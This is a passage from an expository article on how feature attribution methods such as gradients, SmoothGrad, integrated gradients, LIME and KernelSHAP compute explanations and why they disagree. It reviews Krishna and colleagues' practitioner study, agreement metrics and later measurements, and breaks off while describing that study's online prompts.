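# How practitioners choose between feature attributions that disagree

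## What attribution methods compute, and the advice to choose by question

Feature attribution is a way of explaining which parts of an input produced a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as a loan applicant's score or a flag on a hospital scan. When the model is a plain weighted sum, the weights supply the answer. Deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees combine their inputs in ways that nobody can read off directly, so researchers have built methods that take a trained model and one input and return a score for each feature. A positive score means the feature raised the prediction, a negative score means it lowered it, and the size of the score represents how much the feature mattered.

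Specialists call such a list an "explanation", a narrow use of the word. Two methods often return different explanations of the same prediction, which may differ in their top-scoring features, the order of those features, or the sign of a score. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and studied how data scientists deal with it. Researchers commonly reply that the methods measure different things, and that a data scientist should first decide what she wants to know, then use the method that answers that question. Judging that advice takes some knowledge of what the methods compute.

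### Six methods

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. The gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, and integrated gradients are gradient-based, which means they use the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. LIME and KernelSHAP are perturbation-based, which means they change the input and record how the output responds. In the formulas below, f is the model, x is the input, and xᵢ is the value of feature i.

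The gradient method returns the slope itself:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x

The gradient with respect to feature i measures how fast the prediction changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers, on the reasoning that the pixels with the largest gradients in magnitude need to change the least to affect the class score the most.

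Slopes can be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image so slightly that a human could see no difference, and the slope for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to the input n times and average the slopes:

scoreᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + noise, with noise from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad therefore measures the prediction's average sensitivity across inputs near this one. The user decides how near by setting the noise level σ. On their image model, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. However, they judged the results by eye and found that the best noise level varied from image to image.

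Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant. For a weighted sum the estimate is exact, because feature i adds wᵢxᵢ to the total.

Integrated gradients drops the assumption of a constant slope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (for an image classifier, a black image). They travel in a straight line from x′ to x, accumulate the slopes on the way, and multiply by the distance that each feature covered:

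scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between this prediction and the prediction for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input by on/off switches, such as a word present or absent, or a patch of an image visible or greyed out. LIME flips the switches at random, collects the model's output for each variant, and fits a small linear model g to the results. Variants close to the original weigh more:

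choose g to minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z′ is a setting of the switches, z is the corresponding input, and D is a distance. A cap on the number of features keeps g readable, and the weights of g are the scores. The question is which features, by their presence or absence, best account for the model's behaviour around this input in a simple linear summary.

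KernelSHAP is the same kind of regression with a different weighting. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that if each variant has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)]

where M is the number of features, |z′| the number switched on and C(M, |z′|) the number of ways to pick that many, and if the cap on features goes, then the regression yields Shapley values. These come from cooperative game theory, where they are a rule for sharing out a joint payoff:

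scoreᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i

In this formula, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Feature i's score is the change in expected output when feature i is revealed, averaged over every order of revealing the features one at a time. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this input and its expected output when no features are known.

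*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes local from global attribution. Local attribution describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the input, while global attribution describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline. The plain gradient is local in this sense, and SmoothGrad is close to it. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP all involve a baseline. LIME does too, although its L stands for "local", because it switches a feature off by replacing it with something else.

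### One prediction, several correct explanations

A toy credit model shows how far apart correct results can lie. Let x₁ be the number of years an applicant has spent in her current job and x₂ her savings in thousands, and let the model compute

f = 10 · min(x₁, 1) + 2 · x₂

The first year in the job earns ten points and later years earn nothing. Every thousand in savings earns two points. The applicant has three years in the job and two thousand in savings, so her score is 10 + 4 = 14.

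At her current values, another month in the job doesn't change the score, while another thousand in savings adds two points. The gradient is (0, 2), with the job first and savings second. Multiplying by her values of 3 and 2 gives (0, 4) for gradient times input.

For integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0), the straight line to (3, 2) crosses the one-year mark a third of the way along. The slope for the job is 10 before that mark and 0 after it, so the average slope is 10/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 10. Savings have a constant slope of 2 over a distance of 2, which gives 4. The result is (10, 4), which adds up to the full 14 points. Shapley values from the same baseline are also (10, 4), because the two terms of the model simply add, so the job is worth 10 and savings are worth 4 whichever feature is revealed first. LIME also gives (10, 4) if "off" means zero and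 it keeps both features, because the four variants score 14, 10, 4 and 0, and a linear function fits all four perfectly whatever their weights.

Now suppose the baseline is an applicant with five years in the job and five thousand in savings, who scores 20. Both applicants are past the one-year mark, so time in the job contributes nothing to the difference in their scores. Savings contribute 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both return (0, −6).

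| Method | Job | Savings | Question that the result answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | What would a little more of each feature do to her score? |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 4 | In the linear formula that holds at her position (10 + 2x₂), how much does each feature add? |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 10 | 4 | Where did her 14 points come from, compared with an applicant who has neither job nor savings? |
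| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (5, 5) | 0 | −6 | Why did she score six points below an applicant with five years and five thousand? |

The top feature is savings in three rows and the job in the remaining one. Savings count for her in three rows and against her in the last. The arithmetic is correct in every row. A loan officer who used the gradient to explain where her points came from would wrongly tell her that three years of steady work had earned her no points. One who used the (10, 4) result to advise her on raising her score would tell her to stay longer in her job, which would add no more points.

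Gradient times input is off by ten points as an estimate of what would happen if her years in the job fell to zero, because the slope at three years doesn't reflect the cap at one year. It is correct only as a breakdown of the formula that applies at her current inputs, where the ten points are part of the constant. A method can therefore compute its own quantity correctly and still be a poor way to answer the question that prompted its use.

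SmoothGrad's result depends on how much noise the user adds. With a standard deviation of 1 (one year, one thousand), very few of the noisy copies fall below the one-year mark, and the result is about (0.2, 2). With a standard deviation of 4, nearly a third do, and the result is about (3.1, 2), which makes years in the job the top feature. The wider noise also creates impossible applicants, with a negative number of years in the job, and the average includes them.

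Sundararajan and colleagues use almost the same function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1) for the values they consider, to argue that the gradient fails a basic requirement. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must have a non-zero score. By that standard, (0, 2) is a defective attribution. If each method is instead judged by the question it answers, (0, 2) is a correct measure of sensitivity that someone has mistaken for a measure of contribution. The two positions agree on the numbers and on who should avoid the gradient, but differ on whether a method that cannot do one job is flawed or built for another.

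The toy model is additive, which hides finer differences. Sundararajan and colleagues also consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between them x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). Shapley values give each feature a half, because whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". LIME, without an intercept as in the formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, gives each feature between a third and a half, depending on how steeply its weighting falls off with distance. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on SHAP, reports a similar effect more generally: replacing LIME's weighting with the Shapley weighting significantly changes how features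 share the credit for non-linear effects. These differences can be phrased as separate questions (what happens if both features grow in proportion, or if they are added one at a time in random order), but data scientists probably rarely start with either question in mind.

Even the name SHAP covers more than one quantity. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional expectation, which averages the model's output over plausible values of the missing features given the known ones. To make KernelSHAP practical, they assume that features are independent. Suppose a model computes 2 · x₂ and ignores x₁, but in the data x₁ always equals x₂ and both average zero. For the input (2, 2), the independence version returns (0, 4) because the model doesn't use x₁. The conditional version returns (2, 2) because knowing either feature is enough to determine the prediction. The independence version therefore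 suits someone asking whether the model uses a feature, while the conditional version suits someone asking what a feature reveals about the prediction.

### The advice, and what it asks of a practitioner

In the 2024 journal version of their study, Krishna and colleagues recommend defining the goal of an explanation before choosing the method that best meets it. They present this as one approach in an area of active research, and as better than the ad hoc strategies they had observed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify methods by their assumptions. They go further than Krishna and colleagues and call the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct "usually ill-posed".

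The advice sounds like a single act, but it consists of four:

1. State the question, including any comparison it implies. "Why was she refused?" is unfinished until one knows compared with whom.
2. Know which question each available method answers, with its actual baseline and settings.
3. Match the two.
4. Stop treating the other method's result as a rival. If the job scores 10 in one explanation and 0 in another, and the two compare her with different applicants, there is nothing to resolve.

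Each of these can fail separately. A data scientist may have a clear question but not know what baseline her software library uses. She may know both methods thoroughly but have only a vague wish to see what the model is doing. Or she may do everything right, still feel uneasy that another method ranked a different feature first, and go back to trying to decide which method is correct.

There is also some dispute about when two explanations disagree and when they answer different questions. *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, fixes in advance what is being explained (one prediction or the whole model, for instance) and whether scores belong to single features or groups, because changing either would produce a description of something else. Once those are fixed, it counts two explanations as disagreeing if they differ because of how they handle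 absent features or interactions. Under that definition, the (0, 4) and (2, 2) results for correlated features would disagree, but under the advice to choose by question they answer separate questions. Either way, somebody still has to decide which handling of absent features fits the purpose, and that cannot be determined from the scores.

### A selection rule from theory

The most developed attempt to supply the knowledge and the matching is the work of Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that all six methods above, along with two others (Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous noise), do the same thing in different surroundings. Each one approximates the model f near the input by a simple linear model g, and picks the g with the lowest expected error over a neighbourhood of varied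 inputs:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over random variations ξ

The methods differ in two choices. One is the neighbourhood, the set of variations over which the approximation must be accurate. The other is the loss ℓ, which measures error as the squared difference between either the outputs of f and g or their slopes. Han and colleagues call the slope version gradient matching.

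| Method | Neighbourhood around the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add normal noise, in the limit of no noise | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Add normal noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | Scale the whole input by a factor just below 1 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Keep or zero each feature at random, with LIME's weighting | Squared error |
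| KernelSHAP | Keep or zero each feature at random, with the Shapley weighting | Squared error |

On this account, the methods disagree because they approximate the same model over different neighbourhoods with different losses. Their results can differ even when each is accurate for its own neighbourhood and loss. In the credit model, the function 10 + 2x₂, which has the same slopes as the gradient explanation, matches f exactly as long as the variations keep the applicant above one year in the job. For a variation with zero years, it is off by ten points.

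Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error against f that any model in the simple class can achieve. Then for every explanation that does well on one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least d. When f is linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial. They conclude that for any more complicated f, it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

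Han and colleagues add a test for choosing among methods. If the model is as simple as the explanation, the explanation should reproduce the model. For a linear model with weights w and continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w and pass. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, and fail. Han and colleagues point out that a small change to the loss, which amounts to leaving out the multiplication by the input, fixes this for integrated gradients and gradient times input. A similar change to LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion helps with linear models but may not work for others. For example, if the model contains a sine wave that is zero at both the input and the "off" value, switching the feature on and off will not reveal it.

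The resulting rule depends on the type of data. For continuous features, the suitable methods are the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, and the modified forms of integrated gradients and gradient times input. For binary features, they are LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion. None of the eight methods suits discrete features with more than two values, so the user should construct a new one. Within each type, the choice depends on which neighbourhood suits the context.

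Han and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets with continuous features: World Health Organization figures on life expectancy (2,938 observations, 20 features) and applications for home-equity credit (9,871 observations, 24 features). For each dataset they trained one linear model and three neural networks, and they explained 100 test cases with seven methods. As the theory predicts, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar results, and the other five methods formed a second cluster. On the linear models, only the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights. They then altered the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input performed best when they set features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad performed best when they added random noise.

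Because of that last result, practitioners cannot avoid stating a question by computing a faithfulness score, a measure of how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and keeping whichever method scores highest. A test that zeroes features favours methods that zero features, so choosing a test also means choosing a question.

For the credit model, the rule by data type leaves two results that disagree. Both features are continuous, so the rule admits the gradient, which gives (0, 2), and integrated gradients without the final multiplication, which gives (3.3, 2). The job ranks higher in the first result and savings in the second, and only the choice of neighbourhood can decide between them. The (10, 4) result, which shows where her points came from, fails the test for continuous data. Yet Smilkov and colleagues, who were generally wary of multiplying by the input, granted that it makes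 sense for anyone who thinks of importance as contribution to a total. The test of Han and colleagues assumes that the goal is to predict how the model behaves when inputs vary, so a person who wants to account for a score needs a different test.

### Disagreement that comes from error

The main objection to choosing a method by question is that it assumes the methods worked. Some disagreement comes from sampling noise, a bad setting, or a method that has failed on the model at hand, and choosing by question doesn't fix these problems.

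Noise is the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with. LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad all rely on random samples, so the same method can explain one prediction differently on two runs. For KernelSHAP, *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) cites proofs that the estimate is consistent and asymptotically unbiased, so it approaches the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. A difference that shrinks with more samples was therefore noise, but more samples will not bring (0, 2) and (10, 4) together. In their comparison, Krishna and colleagues increased the sample size until the explanations stopped changing much, or set it far above what earlier work recommended, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement they measured.

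Settings are harder, because many of them are part of the question. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on detecting floods in radar images, uses "disagreement" for differences within one method as well as between methods, and notes that when parts of an image are blanked out, the scores change with how the blanking is done. A baseline of (5, 5) is right for comparing the applicant with a better-off one, but wrong if the analyst believed she was comparing with zero. Other settings are not part of the question. LIME by default groups a feature's values into bins to make its output readable, as *FAT Forensics* (2019), a software toolbox, points out. A bin from zero to four years would include applicants on both sides of the one-year cap, and the score for the job would then reflect the bin as much as the applicant. In an image example from Smilkov and colleagues,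 black has the value zero, so any method that multiplies by the input leaves a black ball out of the explanation, even when the model recognised the picture by the ball.

Attribution methods can also simply be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest reporting how well the fit turned out. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME do not hold back any of the varied inputs for validation, so the fit may follow the peculiarities of a small sample. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement on neural networks was similar to or stronger than on logistic regression, and suggest that as models grow more complex the methods may produce "differently false" explanations. A practitioner who sees only two conflicting lists cannot tell whether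 both are correct answers to different questions or both are wrong.

Practitioners can meet this objection by rerunning each method with more samples, finding out its baseline and other settings, and checking how well the approximation fits before asking whether any remaining disagreement comes from the methods answering different questions. This adds considerably to the advice. Checking the fit also brings back the problem of neighbourhoods, since an approximation that fits well on one set of variations may fit poorly on another.

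*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a more radical argument, which applies even to an explanation that is correctly computed and matched to the question. It argues that the scores reveal nothing tangible about the model unless one already knows that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable nearby. The credit example was easy to interpret because the formula was given. Without it, a gradient of (0, 2) at three years and two thousand fits the credit model equally as well as a model that ignores employment entirely, or one in which the score collapses for anybody just short of three years. The gradient correctly describes the model's behavior at one point, but most people who ask about a loan decision want to know more than that. The paper recommends supplying more than a single pointwise explanation, for example a guarantee of how far around the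 input the explanation holds, which none of the six methods provides by default.

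## What practitioners count as disagreement, and how often they meet it

Two explanations conflict in practice only when someone compares them and sees the difference as a problem. To find out whether data scientists do this, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them for 30 minutes each. All worked for technology or financial-services companies in the United States and used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients in their daily work. Sixteen had more than two years' experience with these methods, and the other nine had about 8 to 12 months.

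Twenty-two of the 25 practitioners interviewed said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into some form of disagreement. The interviewers also asked them what counts as a disagreement, so each person presumably used their own definition when judging how often it happens.

### Four criteria, and one that nearly everyone rejected

The interviewees described four kinds of mismatch:

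- **Different top features.** Twenty-one relied on the set of top features more than on anything else in an explanation. They typically looked at the top five to ten.
- **Different signs.** Nineteen looked at whether a feature pushes the prediction up or down. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.
- **Different order among the top features.** Eighteen considered this.
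- **Different order between particular features.** Sixteen checked pairs that they cared about, such as whether salary matters more than credit score in a loan approval.

Almost none of the 25 interviewees counted a difference in scores as disagreement. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns Shapley values. They still wanted the methods to agree on which features matter most and in what order. One interviewee accepted that the values would differ but complained that the explanations failed to give "consistent insights".

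These two views are compatible if the methods measure one quantity on different scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different numbers and rank cities in the same order. But if the methods measure different quantities, as they did in the credit example, there is no more reason to expect matching rankings than matching scores. Sarpong and Commey draw this conclusion from the interviewees' premise, writing that it would be strange if plain gradients and KernelSHAP agreed.

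Still, practitioners have practical reasons to want matching rankings. A data scientist who has to tell a manager which factor drove a decision needs one answer, regardless of why the methods disagree. Agreement can also serve as a check. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement across methods as a practical indicator that an explanation is robust. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply a slope by the input, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Agreement between LIME and a gradient-based method is stronger.

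### From criteria to metrics

Krishna and colleagues turned the four criteria into six metrics. All of them ignore the size of the scores, except to rank the features. Four metrics compare the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores regardless of sign. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in the top k of both explanations) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two metrics compare the order of a set of features that the user selects, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

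rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two lists. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

In this invented example, k = 3 and the model has only four features, all from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. Explanation A gives priors_count (the number of earlier crimes) +0.40, age −0.25 and length_of_stay (time in jail) +0.15, so sex ranks fourth. Explanation B gives age +0.30, priors_count +0.28 and sex −0.10, so length_of_stay ranks fourth.

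| Metric | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Both top threes contain priors_count and age | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | Of these, only priors_count has the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank agreement | Neither holds the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Neither holds the same position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Every feature moves by one position, so 1 − 24/60 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Four of the six pairs keep their order | 2/3 |

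Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or if any of the other metrics is below 0.75. By that rule, A and B disagree on five metrics and agree on the sixth.

The example also shows a problem with ignoring the size of the scores. Age and priors_count are almost tied in B. If B had given age +0.27 instead of +0.30, the two would have swapped places and rank agreement would have risen from 0 to 2/3, though few people would call that a different explanation. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version of rank agreement, which gives partial credit for a near miss and would score the original example at 0.44. They found slightly less disagreement with the softer metrics they tried.

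### How much the six methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues explained models trained on two tabular datasets: COMPAS, which has seven features, and German Credit, which has 20 features describing loan applicants. On each, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. The two tree-based models have no gradients, so the study used only LIME and KernelSHAP to explain them.

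The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, for every metric, k and model. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed. Han and colleagues derived the same division from the methods' neighbourhoods. There were also sharp conflicts on single predictions that were not visible in the averages. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

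Feature agreement on COMPAS was somewhat higher than most of the other metrics, but it is a lenient test there. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features (k = 5) out of only seven, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random rankings would score 0.71 on feature agreement on average, just short of the 0.75 threshold, but only 0.14 on rank agreement. A finding that methods "agree on the top features" of a small dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many features there were.

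Disagreement was more severe on text. Krishna and colleagues used AG News, a collection of news sentences that a model sorts into four topics, and treated each word as a feature. They set k to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which means that on average about one of the top 11 words, or none, held the same position in both lists. Random rankings would score about 0.02, so the methods did better than chance, but not by enough to reassure someone who relies on the order. The gradient and gradient times input had disagreed on tabular data but shared 61 per cent of their top words here, so practitioners cannot assume that methods that agree on one kind of data will agree on another. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

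On images, agreement varied widely between pairs of methods. The model was ResNet-18, which sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the pictures came from another collection, PASCAL VOC 2012. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels) and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels and disagreed strongly with one another. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, was 0.001, effectively zero.

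Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature granularity may account for much of this contrast. That is plausible, because a picture has few superpixels to rank but tens of thousands of pixels, many with nearly equal scores. However, the comparison changed both the methods and the features, so it cannot separate their effects. Sarpong and Commey make granularity one of the first things to check when two methods conflict, along with whether both explain the same model output.

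Measured disagreement also depends on k. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k grew, so the interviewees, who typically read five to ten features, would see more mismatches than someone who reads three. Feature agreement must reach 1 once k covers every feature. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement was stronger on German Credit because having more features in the data may make exact matches of position less likely. When they tested up to 128 features, however, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement did not change drastically, except that rank correlation between the two perturbation-based methods and the rest dropped markedly on the largest dataset.

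### Measurements since then

Researchers have since repeated the measurements many times, usually as a side check in an application paper. Most of these comparisons are between SHAP and LIME, and the results range from close agreement to almost none.

In *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection*, the two methods' top-ten lists had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) of 0.65, or about eight shared features out of ten. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* found between one and four shared features in the top five, with an average of 2.5 for logistic regression and 4 for a random forest. In *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, the rank correlation was 0.83 for a random forest and 0.24 for a single decision tree. That study compared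 SHAP rankings for the whole model with LIME rankings for selected predictions, which under the definition in *GRANITE* describe different things and so cannot disagree. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found the least agreement, with no correlation above 0.11 among SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled across the test set, so a low correlation with it is less surprising.

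LIME often disagrees with other attribution methods. In *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, a study of data-centre cooling, rank correlations among SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, while LIME's correlations with them ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. A practitioner who used only the first three on the same model would have seen little disagreement.

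The metric can also decide which methods seem to agree. *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* compared three methods on 200 small pictures of clothing:

| Pair | Rank correlation, all pixels | Overlap of the top 10 per cent of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.22 | 0.17 |

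Integrated gradients agrees most with LIME when measured by rank correlation, but most with SHAP when measured by overlap. Random selection would give an overlap of about 0.10. Overlap fits the interviewees' practice better, because they tend to read the top features and nobody would look at most of the pixels in the ranking.

Some of the disagreement between methods would also appear between repeated runs of a single method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the feature that ranked first overall kept first place in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. On a third dataset it did so in only 70 per cent, or 80 per cent with a better way of drawing background data. By one distance measure the scores hardly changed between runs, but the top three features kept changing because features with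 close scores easily swap places. In the malware study, LIME's top ten had a stability of 0.73 when the researchers changed only its random seed. That is not far above its overlap of 0.65 with SHAP, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

How the data is prepared can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical features into bins and compared the explanations before and after. With three bins of equal width, SHAP's scores typically shifted by about 5 per cent of the total, which was enough to reorder features in the middle of the list but never changed the top of the ranking. A practitioner who reads ten features might therefore have reported a disagreement that one who reads only the top three would not have noticed. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between runs.

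The interviews asked only about different methods applied to the same prediction, so the 84 per cent does not cover two other kinds of disagreement reported in 2026. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the method fixed and varied the model. Across 24 datasets, it compared the SHAP explanations of models that made the same predictions, and 35.4 per cent of the pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared how stable the explanations of three chest X-ray classifiers were during training. The InceptionV3 network ranked first under one image-attribution method, LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 ranked first under a related method, Grad-CAM++. Data scientists comparing candidate models could run into either problem.

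### How far the 84 per cent reaches

Krishna and colleagues asked about disagreement again in an online survey, which they ran mainly to see how people choose between conflicting explanations. It had 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Five had not used explanation methods in their work, and one more declined to answer because they were not a practitioner. Of the other 19, 14 (74 per cent) said that they observe disagreements in their day-to-day work, compared with the earlier figure of 21 in 25 (84 per cent).

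The ten-point gap between the two figures means little. Even if both groups had been random samples, their 95 per cent confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 65 to 94 per cent for the interviews and from 51 to 88 per cent for the survey. Three of the five survey respondents who answered no said they had not really paid attention to the issue, and excluding them raises the survey's figure to 14 in 16, or 88 per cent. The questions also differed, since the interviewees reported meeting disagreement often, while the survey asked only whether people observed it.

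The survey is also a poor check on the interviews, because 12 people took part in both. Every interviewee worked for a company, and exactly 12 survey participants came from industry, so Krishna and colleagues had almost certainly already interviewed the entire industry half of the survey. The new participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

The way participants were recruited probably raised both figures. Krishna and colleagues found them by emailing explainability groups and related mailing lists, with three companies on the industry side. People in such groups tend to run several methods. Among the 19 participants, 14 used LIME, 14 used SHAP and 13 used some gradient-based method, an average of more than two of these per person. A data scientist who runs only SHAP cannot see methods disagree, and the study does not show how many work that way.

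The closest thing to a fresh sample is the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. About 71 per cent of them had used feature attribution in a recent project, and together they named 16 techniques. Two colleagues explaining the same model could therefore easily get conflicting lists of important features, even if each used only one method. The survey's main findings don't include how often this happens. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to take part, and the same could be true of people who answer emails sent to an explainability group.

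The answers also depend on how strictly people judged disagreement. Someone who expects the top ten words of a news sentence to be in the same order would find a disagreement on nearly every prediction, while someone who only expects SHAP and LIME to share the same top feature might not see one for weeks. The 84 per cent figure combines answers based on such different standards, and the counts for the four criteria don't show how strict each person was.

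Papers that cite the study tend to omit these limits. Elangovan and Ting call it "a large practitioner study" in which 84 per cent of users encounter conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey summarise its measurements as median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, although the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90 on images. The evidence on how often practitioners meet disagreement at work comes from 21 interviewees from American technology and finance companies, nearly all of whom routinely use several methods, and 14 survey respondents, some of whom were also interviewed.

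## What data scientists did when shown two conflicting explanations

In the online part of their study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on. The headline result is that 86 per cent of respondents either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve a disagreement. That figure is based on only 14 people's answers to a question about their ordinary work, asked at the end of the session. The main exercise, in which all 25 took part, gives a fuller picture of which explanations people chose and why.

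### Five prompts about a criminal defendant

The participants were the same 13 academics and 12 industry employees who answered the survey questions on how often people encounter explanations that disagree. The paper's introduction calls them "another set" of participants, but 12 of the 25 had already been interviewed, so they knew what interested the researchers before they saw any prompts.

All the explanations were for predictions made by one neural network. The network learned to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had rated a defendant as high or low risk. It got 84 per cent of the test cases right. Krishna and colleagues picked the COMPAS dataset because it has only seven features: age, sex, race, number of earlier crimes, time spent in jail, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the defendant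 reoffended within two years.

Participants began with a page that described each of the six methods in one line, with links to the original papers and a note that they did not need to understand the methods any further. Most of the lines described a calculation, such as "the gradient of the model at the input" for the gradient method. Integrated gradients was described as a modification of the gradient method that satisfies two axioms. None of the lines mentioned a baseline. The line on gradient times input was wrong if taken literally, because it described a dot product, which is a single number, while the method returns one score per feature.

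Each prompt then showed two methods' explanations for one defendant, as coloured bars for all seven features. Participants had to assume that the model had correctly predicted high risk. They answered up to four questions, with no time limit:

1. How far do the two explanations agree? The options were "completely agree", "mostly agree", "mostly disagree" and "completely disagree".
2. Why?
3. Which explanation would you rely on? The options were the two methods and "it depends". Anyone who had answered "completely agree" skipped this question and the next.
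4. Why?

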